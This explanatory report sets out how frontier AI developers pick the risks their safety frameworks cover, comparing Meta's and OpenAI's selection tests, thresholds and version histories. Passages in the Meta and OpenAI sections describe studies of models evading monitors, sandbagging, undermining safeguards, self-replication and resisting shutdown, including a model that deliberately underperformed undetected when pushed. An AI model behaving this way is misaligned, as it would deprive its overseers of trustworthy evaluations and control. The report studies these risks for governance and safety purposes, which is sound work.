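# How frontier AI developers choose which risks their safety frameworks cover

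## Safety frameworks and the choice of which risks to cover

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which severe risks it will test its most capable models for, and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve such documents, defines them as policies on how companies "identify, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI". These risks include a pathogen engineered with a chatbot's help and a model that its operators can no longer shut down. Companies deal with wrong answers and offensive text under other policies.

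METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted the first one that September. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve frameworks by December 2025. The other nine came from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but laws in California and the European Union have since made parts of the practice mandatory. As the legal deadlines approached, five of the largest developers published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies.

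### What a place on the list sets in motion

Most frameworks are divided into risk domains, each a kind of harm or dangerous capability that the developer handles as one unit, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. For each domain, the developer describes in a threat model who or what could cause the harm with an AI model, and by which steps. It then uses the threat model to set one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which it must apply stronger safeguards. In a common biological threat model, a person with some scientific training but no weapons expertise asks an AI model for help. A model meets OpenAI's threshold for this case, which METR reprints, if it can give such a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" here means beyond what the tools available in 2021 could offer.

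OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels of capability. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. A model at the Critical level could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and must have safeguards in place even during development. A Capabilities Report assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report describes the design of the safeguards and the evidence that they work. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, reviews both reports and recommends a course of action to the company's leadership, which decides. A committee of the board oversees those decisions under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

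The tests behind the reports measure dangerous capabilities only indirectly. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, OpenAI explains that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score does not establish that the model has it. OpenAI has therefore sometimes treated a model as over the threshold because the company could not show that it was under.

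Something like this happened in the cyberattack domain in August 2026. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level, but concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required its strictest security for all work on Astra, kept many training and evaluation jobs paused until they met the new standard, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It estimates that such monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model. If the framework had not covered cyberattacks, it would have contained no level for Astra to reach. OpenAI might have acted anyway, since it was already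 being pushed to tighten security after another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Developers may still address the risks that their safety frameworks leave out, but they do so by other means. Since April 2025, OpenAI has handled persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, through its Model Spec (the document that describes how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise cites the company's usage policy and its research on societal impacts for concerns that the policy does not cover. However, risks handled this way do not go through the process of setting thresholds, reporting against them, and using those reports in release decisions.

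Companies also differ in how firmly that chain binds them. In the third version of its policy, Anthropic separated the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to check first that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and to announce it.

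### Domains, thresholds and safeguards

Arguments about safety frameworks often conflate three decisions: which risk domains to cover, where to set the threshold within a domain, and which safeguards to require once a model reaches it. Anthropic has revised all three at different times, so they are easy to distinguish in its framework's version history.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a safeguard by removing sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard has to stop, but it left its list of risks and its thresholds unchanged. In May 2026 it changed a threshold by rewriting the level of ability that counts as help with novel chemical and biological weapons. The third version of its policy changed the domains. The older policy had a single heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, whereas the two weapons-production thresholds in the current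 text name only chemical and biological ones. Someone who reads that a company has "weakened its framework" needs to know whether it changed a domain, a threshold or a safeguard. The choice of domains comes first logically, because questions of threshold and safeguard arise only for domains the framework covers.

Companies that cover the same domain may set different thresholds for it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cover biological weapons. OpenAI's High threshold concerns helping novices create known threats. Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons also concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, but it adds that the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework covered help to actors with low to medium resources that would add to expected harm "at severe scale". A model could plausibly meet one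 of these thresholds but not the others.

A framework can also list a risk domain without setting a threshold for it. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, all except those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes harmful manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and does not set levels for it like those it sets for cyberattacks.

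The number of risk domains in a framework is a poor guide to how much it covers, because some companies define their domains more broadly than others. xAI has two, malicious use and loss of control, and puts both biological and cyber weapons under malicious use. Google DeepMind had five in the version that METR compared. It is more useful to compare frameworks by subject. In METR's table of December 2025, eleven of the twelve frameworks include biological weapons in some form and ten name cyberattacks. Six name automated AI research, meaning models that speed up the development of further models. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation. Cohere's list differs from the others and covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code.

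### What the companies promised in Seoul

Most of these frameworks stem from a shared set of voluntary commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that sixteen organisations had agreed to them. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Samsung, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

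Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. Signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. They also promised to describe their mitigations and to say in advance what they would do if a model reached a threshold. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model. The later paragraphs cover responsibility and resources inside the company, public transparency, and the role of governments, academics and other outsiders in assessing the risks.

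The text does not name any risk domains. It does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, and it neither defines "severe" nor gives a figure for it. It mentions cybersecurity as a way for companies to protect their model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model. The UK government's press release gave only one example of a risk, the misuse of technology by bad actors.

The companies therefore kept the choice of risks and had little duty to explain it. Signatories must give reasons for their thresholds, but no paragraph requires them to explain why they list one risk and not another. The closest provision is a sentence in the preamble that commits companies to publicly disclose and explain changes in their approach as the science develops. On a natural reading, that applies to a company that drops a domain, but hardly to one that never listed it.

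Companies differ widely in how severe a harm must be to count. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilization of global systems. OpenAI's document for regulators defines severe harm to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index from late 2025, lists six signatories that had yet to publish a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

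### Four ways to justify a list

A selection criterion is a stated condition that a risk must meet before a framework covers it. Some developers do not state one, and those that give reasons for their choice of risks do so in different ways.

Some developers set explicit tests for which risks to cover. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk from it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new (beyond what people can already do without frontier AI) and either instantaneous or irremediable. Explicit tests are useful because outsiders can apply them too, including to risks the company left out. But much of the outcome still depends on how strictly the company interprets words like "plausible". Requiring a risk to be measurable may also exclude a risk, however large, because the science of measuring it is immature.

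In the passage that METR quotes, Google DeepMind analyses the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines its thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. The same analysis therefore determines both the domains and the thresholds, and it leaves out any path that nobody at the company foresaw.

Anthropic gives reasons for particular entries. For example, its automated research category includes energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now the company evaluates only AI research. It explains that AI research suits current systems' strengths, is easier to assess, and could by itself make all the other threats develop very quickly. Such reasons explain why a risk is included, but are less helpful for understanding why another is left out.

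Finally, a developer can take its list of risks from the law. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet requirements in California and the European Union, and the document covers cyber offense, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It is then largely up to the people who drafted the rules to justify the choice of those four risks.

OpenAI therefore has two risk lists in force, and only the one it wrote for regulators includes manipulation. The other, which it built from its own tests, is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as the foundation of its approach. Even in the regulatory document, OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits many manipulation risks better than testing before it. Since the technology and the company are the same in both cases, the difference must come from how OpenAI chose the risks for each list.

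### Versions in force

Developers revise their safety frameworks often, so a statement about what one covers needs a version and a date. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework since 2023, and METR's *Published company policies* lists 3.4 as the newest. In April 2026, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with a broader document under a new name, which it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models are approaching or reaching thresholds that date mostly from 2023.

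The main frameworks as of 5 December 2026:

| Developer | Framework | Current version | Earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 1.0 (September 2023) to 3.3 (May 2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | First version, December 2023 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | None |
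| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | 1.0 (May 2024), 2.0 (February 2025), 3.0 (September 2025) |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 8 April 2026 | Frontier AI Framework |

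## Meta's four tests for catastrophic outcomes

In a footnote to its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework with partly informing its selection criteria. Meta had published that document on 3 February, just before the Paris summit, which was the deadline for the Seoul signatories' frameworks. Meta was a prominent advocate of open models, whose weights anyone can download, so its acceptance that some models might be too dangerous to release was notable. The Center for AI Policy (2025), an advocacy group, called this "a refreshing concession" in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, but also found "concerning omissions and ambiguities" in Meta's text.

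### Working backwards from the harm

Meta (2025) bases its framework on "a set of catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent". A developer could instead start from what models can do, and set a threshold at, say, a certain skill in biology. Meta argues that the same capability can serve good and bad ends, and that capabilities keep changing while the outcomes worth preventing stay much the same. It also wanted to avoid rating a model as dangerous merely because someone might in principle misuse one of its capabilities.

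Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome, and its staff and outside experts trace the causal pathways that could lead to it. For each pathway, they write one or more threat scenarios, each describing what a particular kind of attacker would do with the model. They then derive "enabling capabilities" from each scenario, which are the skills the model would need for the attacker to succeed. Meta first checks a new model for these capabilities, and only if it finds them does it investigate whether the model could carry out the whole scenario.

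A threat scenario in the 2025 framework covers only part of the pathway to a catastrophe. A terrorist cell, for example, would also need materials and a place to work. Meta therefore tries to pick a part of the pathway that every successful attempt must include. Meta reasons that if the model cannot get an attacker past that part, the catastrophe stays out of reach. If the model can, Meta pauses development and looks for other barriers on the pathway. When it finds one, it adds a new scenario to the framework and can move the model down from the critical risk level to the high one. The extra barrier may well be real, but this procedure has Meta looking for more barriers just when it has found that the model can get an attacker past the ones it wrote down in advance.

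The phrase "uniquely enable" has a more serious problem. Meta counted a model as critical only if it would uniquely enable a scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without this particular model. If Meta and a rival each had a model that could guide a small group through making a weapon, neither model would be unique. Read literally, the test would then count neither as critical, even though anyone with access to either model could get the guidance they needed.

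### The tests themselves

Meta includes an outcome only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- Plausible: Meta can "identify a causal pathway" to the outcome and define at least one "simulatable" threat scenario along it.
- Catastrophic: the outcome would do harm on a large scale, with effects that are "devastating, and potentially irreversible".
- Net new: nobody can yet bring the outcome about "with existing tools and resources", at least not on the scale, at the cost or by the kind of attacker that Meta describes.
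- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people either feel its catastrophic impacts at once or cannot escape them, because no workable remedy exists.

Meta said it wanted a framework that it could put into practice and that would let it base decisions on evidence. This is why its plausibility test includes the word "simulatable", which makes the test stricter than its name suggests. Like OpenAI's separate measurability test, it can exclude a risk that nobody yet knows how to study.

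Meta's net new and timing tests are both fairly loose. An old weapon meets the net new test if AI would make it available to people who could not have made it before. The timing test requires an outcome to be either instantaneous or irremediable, so a slow harm can pass if nobody could repair it. Meta sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage for an outcome to count as catastrophic.

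The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, soon offered similar reasoning. It said some risks get special treatment because they are large in scale, have a credible pathway to extreme harm, and could have instantaneous or irreversible impacts.

### One outcome, test by test

Meta publishes the outcomes that passed its four tests, but not its reasoning about each. A useful example is the outcome it labels CB 1, the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill.

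Meta gives two threat scenarios for CB 1. In one, a small cell acquires enough scientific and operational ability to succeed at complex chemical and biological work. In the other, the cell can consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. Researchers can simulate parts of both without making a weapon, so CB 1 is plausible in Meta's sense. One method on Meta's list is the uplift study, which compares people who have the model with a control group that has only existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. If the people with the model get much further with a harmless stand-in for the real protocol, the scenario looks more credible.

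It is harder for outsiders to judge whether this outcome is catastrophic. Meta does not define "medium-impact", and a single attack with such a weapon might not cause large-scale devastation. The word "proliferation" is probably what matters, because many groups with medium-impact weapons could do more damage than one.

The weapons in CB 1 are already known, so the net new risk is that more people could make them. CB 1 passes the net new test if small groups without much skill cannot make these weapons with existing tools. It passes the timing test more easily, because a chemical weapon injures people at once, and deaths from an infection, which takes longer to show, cannot be undone.

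Meta's third cyber outcome, widespread economic damage from long-running fraud, fits the tests less well, and Meta seems to have applied them somewhat loosely. Its example is "pig butchering", in which a swindler befriends a victim online, often for weeks, before taking their savings. Criminals already do this on a large scale, so the outcome is net new only because Meta specifies that AI would run the whole operation for significantly less than the same services cost on the black market. The losses also build up victim by victim rather than instantaneously, and victims sometimes get money back. Meta could argue that losses spread over so many people are irremediable in practice, but it does not.

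### What the 2025 list left out

The 2025 framework covers two risk domains, cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, with three outcomes in each. One cybersecurity outcome is fraud. The other two are an automated break-in at a well-protected company and the automated discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them. In two of the three chemical and biological outcomes, skilled groups might obtain high-impact biological weapons equivalent to known ones or develop new ones.

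Meta's list omits nuclear and radiological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research and manipulation, though each was on at least one other developer's list that year. Meta said it wanted to concentrate on "the most urgent catastrophic outcomes" rather than spread its efforts across theoretical risks that its technology might never plausibly present. It does not explain each omission, so a reader cannot tell which of the four tests nuclear weapons failed, or whether Meta applied the tests to them at all.

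Meta may never have applied the four tests to loss of control. It defined threat modelling as identifying "how different threat actors could leverage frontier AI" to produce a catastrophe. If a model acts against its operators on its own initiative, no threat actor is using it, so the definition does not obviously cover the case. The 2025 text mentions automated AI research only as a capability that might make a model more dangerous in the listed domains, and it mentions deception as something that might make a model's test results unreliable.

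### The framework of 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of 7 April 2026 keeps all four tests, three of them word for word. Meta changed the net new test, which now makes the comparison with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". Under the old wording, chatbots already on the market counted as existing tools, so an outcome could have dropped off the list because AI had made it achievable. OpenAI had avoided this problem in April 2025 with a similar qualification about frontier AI. Meta did not make the same change to its definition of an uplift study, in which the control group may still use existing AI models. Such a study measures what a new model adds to the old ones, and could miss a danger that grew in small steps over several generations of models.

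Meta also added a short passage on what the tests exclude. It writes that some catastrophic harms may unfold gradually or be partially remediable. These harms "remain serious", but Meta deals with them through other processes. The passage does not mention manipulation, but it is the closest Meta comes to explaining why manipulation is still not on the list.

Meta changed the domains, the thresholds and the required responses all at once:

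| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |
| Emerging risks, not yet covered | None named | Nuclear and radiological; physical autonomy |
| Main test for a critical model | Would uniquely enable a threat scenario | Could substantially contribute to one during continued development |
| Main test for a high-risk model | Gives significant uplift towards a scenario | Could substantially contribute to one if deployed |
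| Response at the critical level | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| Response at the high level | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |

The last two rows weaken the framework less than their labels suggest. Even in 2025, Meta planned to add mitigations to a high-risk model until the risk was moderate, and to stop work on a critical model only until it had found adequate mitigations. A model can also reach the critical level more easily now. To "substantially contribute", it need only be a material factor in the outcome, and the existence of an equally capable rival no longer rules this out. A model can still reach the critical level under "uniquely enable" if Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment.

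Meta also rewrote the cyber outcomes. In 2025, an automated break-in at one well-protected company counted as catastrophic regardless of the damage it caused. All three outcomes now include "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", which ties them more closely to the catastrophic test. Meta does not say how large a financial loss must be to count as significant.

Meta thinks the emerging risks are worth investigating now, but considers the methods for evaluating them too immature to include these risks in the framework proper. It has another reason to leave out nuclear weapons, since the main obstacle to building them is getting the materials, and an AI model can supply only expertise. Physical autonomy means AI that operates machines in the world, such as a swarm of commercial drones that injures people. Meta might rule this danger out by testing whether the model can fly a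 simulated drone from down the street onto a particular piece of furniture inside a house. If the model fails in a simple simulation, Meta may conclude that it could not do this in reality.

### Loss of control and the four tests

Meta had to change its definitions before its framework could cover loss of control. Threat modelling now means identifying how frontier AI "could contribute to" catastrophic outcomes, and a scenario includes threat actors only where they are relevant. When it announced the new framework, Meta said it made the change because more advanced models work with greater autonomy and it wanted to check whether the controls on them work as intended.

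Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could have a significant impact on the world, and have no feasible way of regaining that power. Meta thinks many of the catastrophes that might follow are unforeseeable, so instead of trying to list them, it names two failures of control as outcomes. Either the company can no longer evaluate a model's safety before deployment, or it can no longer monitor the model's behaviour in operation. Meta argues that many routes to disaster involve one or both. One scenario is that automated AI research leads to new capabilities emerging faster than the company can evaluate them.

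These outcomes pass the plausibility test because Meta can simulate parts of them. To study the loss of monitoring, for example, Meta gives a model a main task and a side task with competing objectives, and measures whether it can do both without getting much worse at either. If the model succeeds, Meta runs a harder version in which it must also get past a monitoring system undetected. The outcomes are net new almost by definition, because they involve losing control of AI and so could not happen without it.

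Loss of control meets the other two tests less easily. A broken monitor is not itself a devastating event, so Meta assumes, in a footnote, that catastrophic harm "would eventually materialize" once a system stopped performing as intended. Because that harm would not be instantaneous, the outcomes must qualify as irremediable. They do under Meta's definition of loss of control, but a company that could no longer monitor one model might still be able to switch it off. The assumption seems a reasonable precaution, but it departs from Meta's original method of naming the catastrophe first and then looking for the paths to it. Meta acknowledges that its approach here is "relatively distinct".

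Two other failures remain among the emerging risks. As people come to depend on AI systems, they may gradually lose the ability to understand and override the systems' decisions. A model may also escape containment, for instance by copying its own weights to outside computers.

Meta has used the three domains for its releases since April 2026. In the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risks of the language model Muse Spark acceptable in all three. For its successor, Muse Spark 1.1, Meta (2026) could not rule out the high-risk level before safeguards in both the chemical and biological domain and cybersecurity, but rated the model "moderate or lower" for loss of control. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model card for Muse Wonder covers the same domains. Meta again could not rule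 out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, but rated the risk remaining with safeguards as moderate or lower in every domain.

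## OpenAI's five tests and its split between tracked and research categories

OpenAI published a list of risks sixteen months before it published explicit tests for choosing them. Its first Preparedness Framework, released as a beta on 18 December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy (OpenAI, 2023). It also set up a workstream to look for kinds of catastrophic risk the company had not yet thought of. OpenAI rated its models in each category on a scale from low to critical and, according to Fortune (2025), promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk".

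In a progress report for the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it was working on a new version of its framework with refined thresholds and mitigations. That version came out on 15 April and also changed the list of risks. OpenAI kept cybersecurity on the main list and removed persuasion from the framework. It split CBRN, keeping biological and chemical capabilities on the main list and moving nuclear and radiological ones to a new second list. It also split model autonomy, keeping AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research) on the main list and moving long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to the second.

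In Version 2, OpenAI replaced its separate workstream for unknown risks with a "holistic risk assessment". For this, it draws on its own research and, where it sees fit, on academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government.

### The five tests

OpenAI calls the capabilities on its main list Tracked Categories. A capability belongs there if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

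A risk is plausible if OpenAI can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm. OpenAI sets no minimum probability for that pathway. A risk is measurable if OpenAI can "construct or adopt" evaluations of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". This wording does not require the evaluations to exist yet, but OpenAI must be able to make them. Unlike Meta, OpenAI tests measurability separately from plausibility, so it can accept that a risk is plausible and still decline to track it.

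To count as severe, a risk needs at least one plausible threat model in which thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set the threshold this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it deals with smaller harms elsewhere in its safety work. The economic threshold is at least a hundred times the $1 billion threshold in the document OpenAI wrote for regulators. The definition has no time limit and doesn't require the deaths or losses to come from a single event.

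A risk is net new if nobody could currently bring about the outcome "as described" with existing tools and resources, such as those available in 2021, but without frontier AI. The description includes the scale of the harm, who causes it and what it costs them. The 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so OpenAI avoids the problem that Meta had with its 2025 wording.

OpenAI departs from that baseline when its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", which depends on what rivals have released and how well they have protected it. So a rival's release should not take biology off OpenAI's list, but it could affect how much protection OpenAI thinks a model needs.

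The last test is that once the outcome has occurred, its severe harms must be either "immediately felt" or "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

### How the tests work together

A risk must pass all five tests to be tracked. As in Meta's framework, a harm passes the timing test if it is either sudden or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI presents the tests as a way to find the capabilities it most needs to prepare for in advance, which helps explain why it considers novelty and timing. A company can learn about familiar harms from past misuse of its products, but it has no such experience with a harm that nobody has been able to cause before. When a harm is immediate or can't be remedied, the first case comes too late to learn from. OpenAI can watch for slow, remediable harms and respond as they appear, which is reasonable as long as somebody notices the harm and traces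 it back to the model.

OpenAI tracks a whole category if one risk in it qualifies. For example, it considers chemical threats potentially less severe than biological ones, and it prioritizes biological evaluations and applies their results to the category that contains both. Which risks are tracked therefore depends heavily on where OpenAI draws the boundaries between categories. If it had kept CBRN as one category, the biological risk alone would have kept nuclear weapons in a tracked category.

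### New outcomes by existing routes

The net new test requires a risk to be new, which seems at first to conflict with OpenAI's own thresholds. A model can reach the High level by making an existing risk worse, and only the Critical level requires a new route to severe harm.

The test and the thresholds are compatible because OpenAI applies the test to outcomes and the thresholds to the routes that lead to them. Bioterrorism is an existing route to mass death, but a mass-casualty attack by someone with only basic training would be a new outcome, because such a person could not have carried one out with the tools of 2021. In cybersecurity, the scale would be new, since criminals already attack computer systems but a model could automate the attacks and greatly increase their number.

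On this reading, whether a harm counts as net new depends on how narrowly it is described. Suppose criminals already cause some harm at a cost of $100 per victim, and a model would cut the cost to $90. Nobody can do it for $90 without frontier AI, so the outcome is net new. It might also pass the severity test, because OpenAI applies that test to the whole harm, not just the part the model adds. OpenAI presumably would not track a capability on such grounds, but the tests include no rule for deciding when a description is too narrow. A company could also err by describing a harm too broadly. If it calls the harm "fraud" or "propaganda", it can truthfully say that people have done this for centuries, and the harm would not count as net new.

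### A novice and a known pathogen

OpenAI does not publish its reasoning for each test, but it has published most of what a reader needs to apply the tests to biological risk. The High threshold in that category concerns a novice with only basic technical training who wants to create a known threat.

The risk is plausible because OpenAI can identify where a novice gets stuck and how a model might help. It thinks one of the main obstacles is hands-on laboratory skill, including the ability to work out why a procedure failed. An experienced scientist could coach a novice through such problems, and a capable enough model might do the same.

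On measurability, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four evaluations linked to this threshold. Each consists of questions about laboratory work or the skills behind it, and OpenAI compares the model's score with a cutoff based on human experts' performance.

| Evaluation | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
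| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some questions of this kind, so it counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper bound on what the model can do. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra exceeded the threshold only because of this adjustment. With three of the four scores above the threshold, OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution. It suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to be informative, and says that studies of people working in real laboratories may change the conclusion. Evidently a risk can count as measurable while much remains uncertain. OpenAI can measure how well a model answers questions about laboratory work, but it has to infer from this how far a novice would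 get.

OpenAI writes that attacks by novices would become more likely and more frequent, but it does not estimate how many people they would kill. For the Critical threshold, which covers new agents as dangerous as those in the highest US priority class, it expects that millions could die. A known pathogen that spreads easily could plausibly kill thousands, which is enough to meet the severity test.

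OpenAI can call this risk net new only because its description specifies who would carry out the attack. Skilled scientists could work with known pathogens long before 2021.

The timing test is not clear-cut for biology, because an infection takes days or weeks to cause illness and doctors have vaccines or treatments for some known diseases. Still, many people could die before a health service distributed them, and those deaths could not be reversed. A disease that is easy enough to treat might fail the test, but biology would stay on the list because one sufficiently dangerous pathogen is enough to keep it there.

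### A hypothetical fraud with slow losses

Suppose criminals use a model to run investment scams on 100 million people over five years, and each victim loses $3,000 on average. The total loss would be $300 billion.

The risk is plausible because the pathway is easy to describe. OpenAI could probably measure it by testing how well a model wins the trust of simulated victims, although real losses would also depend on banks and the police. The fraud is severe if OpenAI adds up the losses of many victims over several years, as its definition allows, because the total is then in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It is net new if criminals without frontier AI could not deceive as many people, or do it as cheaply.

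The fraud probably fails the test on timing, because the harm is not immediately severe and most of it is not inevitable. If the losses accumulate evenly, the victims have lost $5 billion after the first month, far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. In the years that follow, banks can block payments, the police can make arrests and OpenAI can close accounts.

Whether the fraud counts as irremediable depends on whether "remediate" means making up for losses that have already happened or stopping them before they become severe. The fraud seems irremediable under the first meaning, since few victims would get their money back, but OpenAI's use of the word "inevitable" favours the second. Meta includes large-scale fraud in its framework under a nearly identical timing test, so two companies can reach different results from almost the same wording. If OpenAI decided that the fraud failed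 the test, it would be left to usage policies and account monitoring, however large the total losses became.

### Two routes into a Research Category

A capability that does not meet the five tests can still become a Research Category if it could cause or contribute to severe harm and OpenAI thinks it should start preparing now. OpenAI gives two possible reasons. Some capabilities need more research and threat modelling before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards that protect against the tracked risks. Version 2 has five Research Categories:

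| Research Category | The capability | OpenAI's potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions, enough for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
| Sandbagging | Performing very differently in safety or capability tests from how it performs in real use | Find a way of testing that overcomes it, or assume a conservative upper bound |
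| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown, gaining resources and committing crimes that add up to severe harm, without using tracked capabilities | Make it a Tracked Category |
| Undermining Safeguards | Acting against its own safeguards, for example by deception or by colluding with the models that oversee it | Require safeguards that hold up against this behaviour |
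| Nuclear and Radiological | Enabling a radiological threat, or enabling or greatly speeding up a nuclear one, without detection | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

OpenAI does not say which reason applies to each category, but the reason is clear for most. It still has to work out how to study nuclear and radiological capabilities and autonomous replication. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards matter because they would make its tests and protections less reliable. Both reasons apply to long-range autonomy. OpenAI considers the threat model immature and warns that a model with this ability and High cyber skills might bypass the company's monitoring and the isolated environments in which it runs models. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and limit all the other risks.

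The reason a category is on the research list affects whether OpenAI is ever likely to track it. OpenAI could start tracking autonomous replication once it has a mature threat model and a good way to measure the ability. Better measurement would do less to make sandbagging a Tracked Category, because a model that hides its abilities during a test has not yet harmed anyone. If the tests are read strictly, sandbagging could remain a Research Category however good models become at it, even though OpenAI relies on models showing their real abilities in tests to rate them in every Tracked Category.

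OpenAI already has some results on these behaviours. When its researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform without the monitors catching it, and could sometimes get past them during assigned sabotage tasks. The system card reports these results under alignment and monitoring, while its preparedness ratings cover only the three Tracked Categories. It rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement.

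The finding is also incomplete under the framework's own definitions. OpenAI defines sandbagging and undermining safeguards as an "ability and propensity", so it has to test what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Instructing a model to evade the monitors tests only its ability. In its ordinary alignment tests, OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions, but acknowledges that a model may recognise when it is being tested.

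### What each status obliges OpenAI to do

For a Tracked Category, OpenAI must maintain a threat model with capability thresholds and measure the capability at each covered deployment. Covered deployments include every frontier model it plans to release, as well as agents for internal use if they are a substantial advance on what existed before. OpenAI also commits to publishing the scope of its tests for major deployments and its reasons for deciding to deploy.

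The requirements at the High level differ by category. For self-improvement, OpenAI requires only stronger security controls. For biology and chemistry, it also requires safeguards against misuse before an external release. For cybersecurity, it requires all of this plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, OpenAI is to halt further development in all three categories until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

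The duties for a Research Category are much lighter. OpenAI commits to developing the threat model, improving the science of measurement and publishing summaries of its findings "where feasible". A Research Category has no threshold, so no result automatically delays a release. It can, however, make the rules stricter for a model that is already High or Critical in a Tracked Category. For example, the long-range autonomy category adds a requirement for an extra safeguards report.

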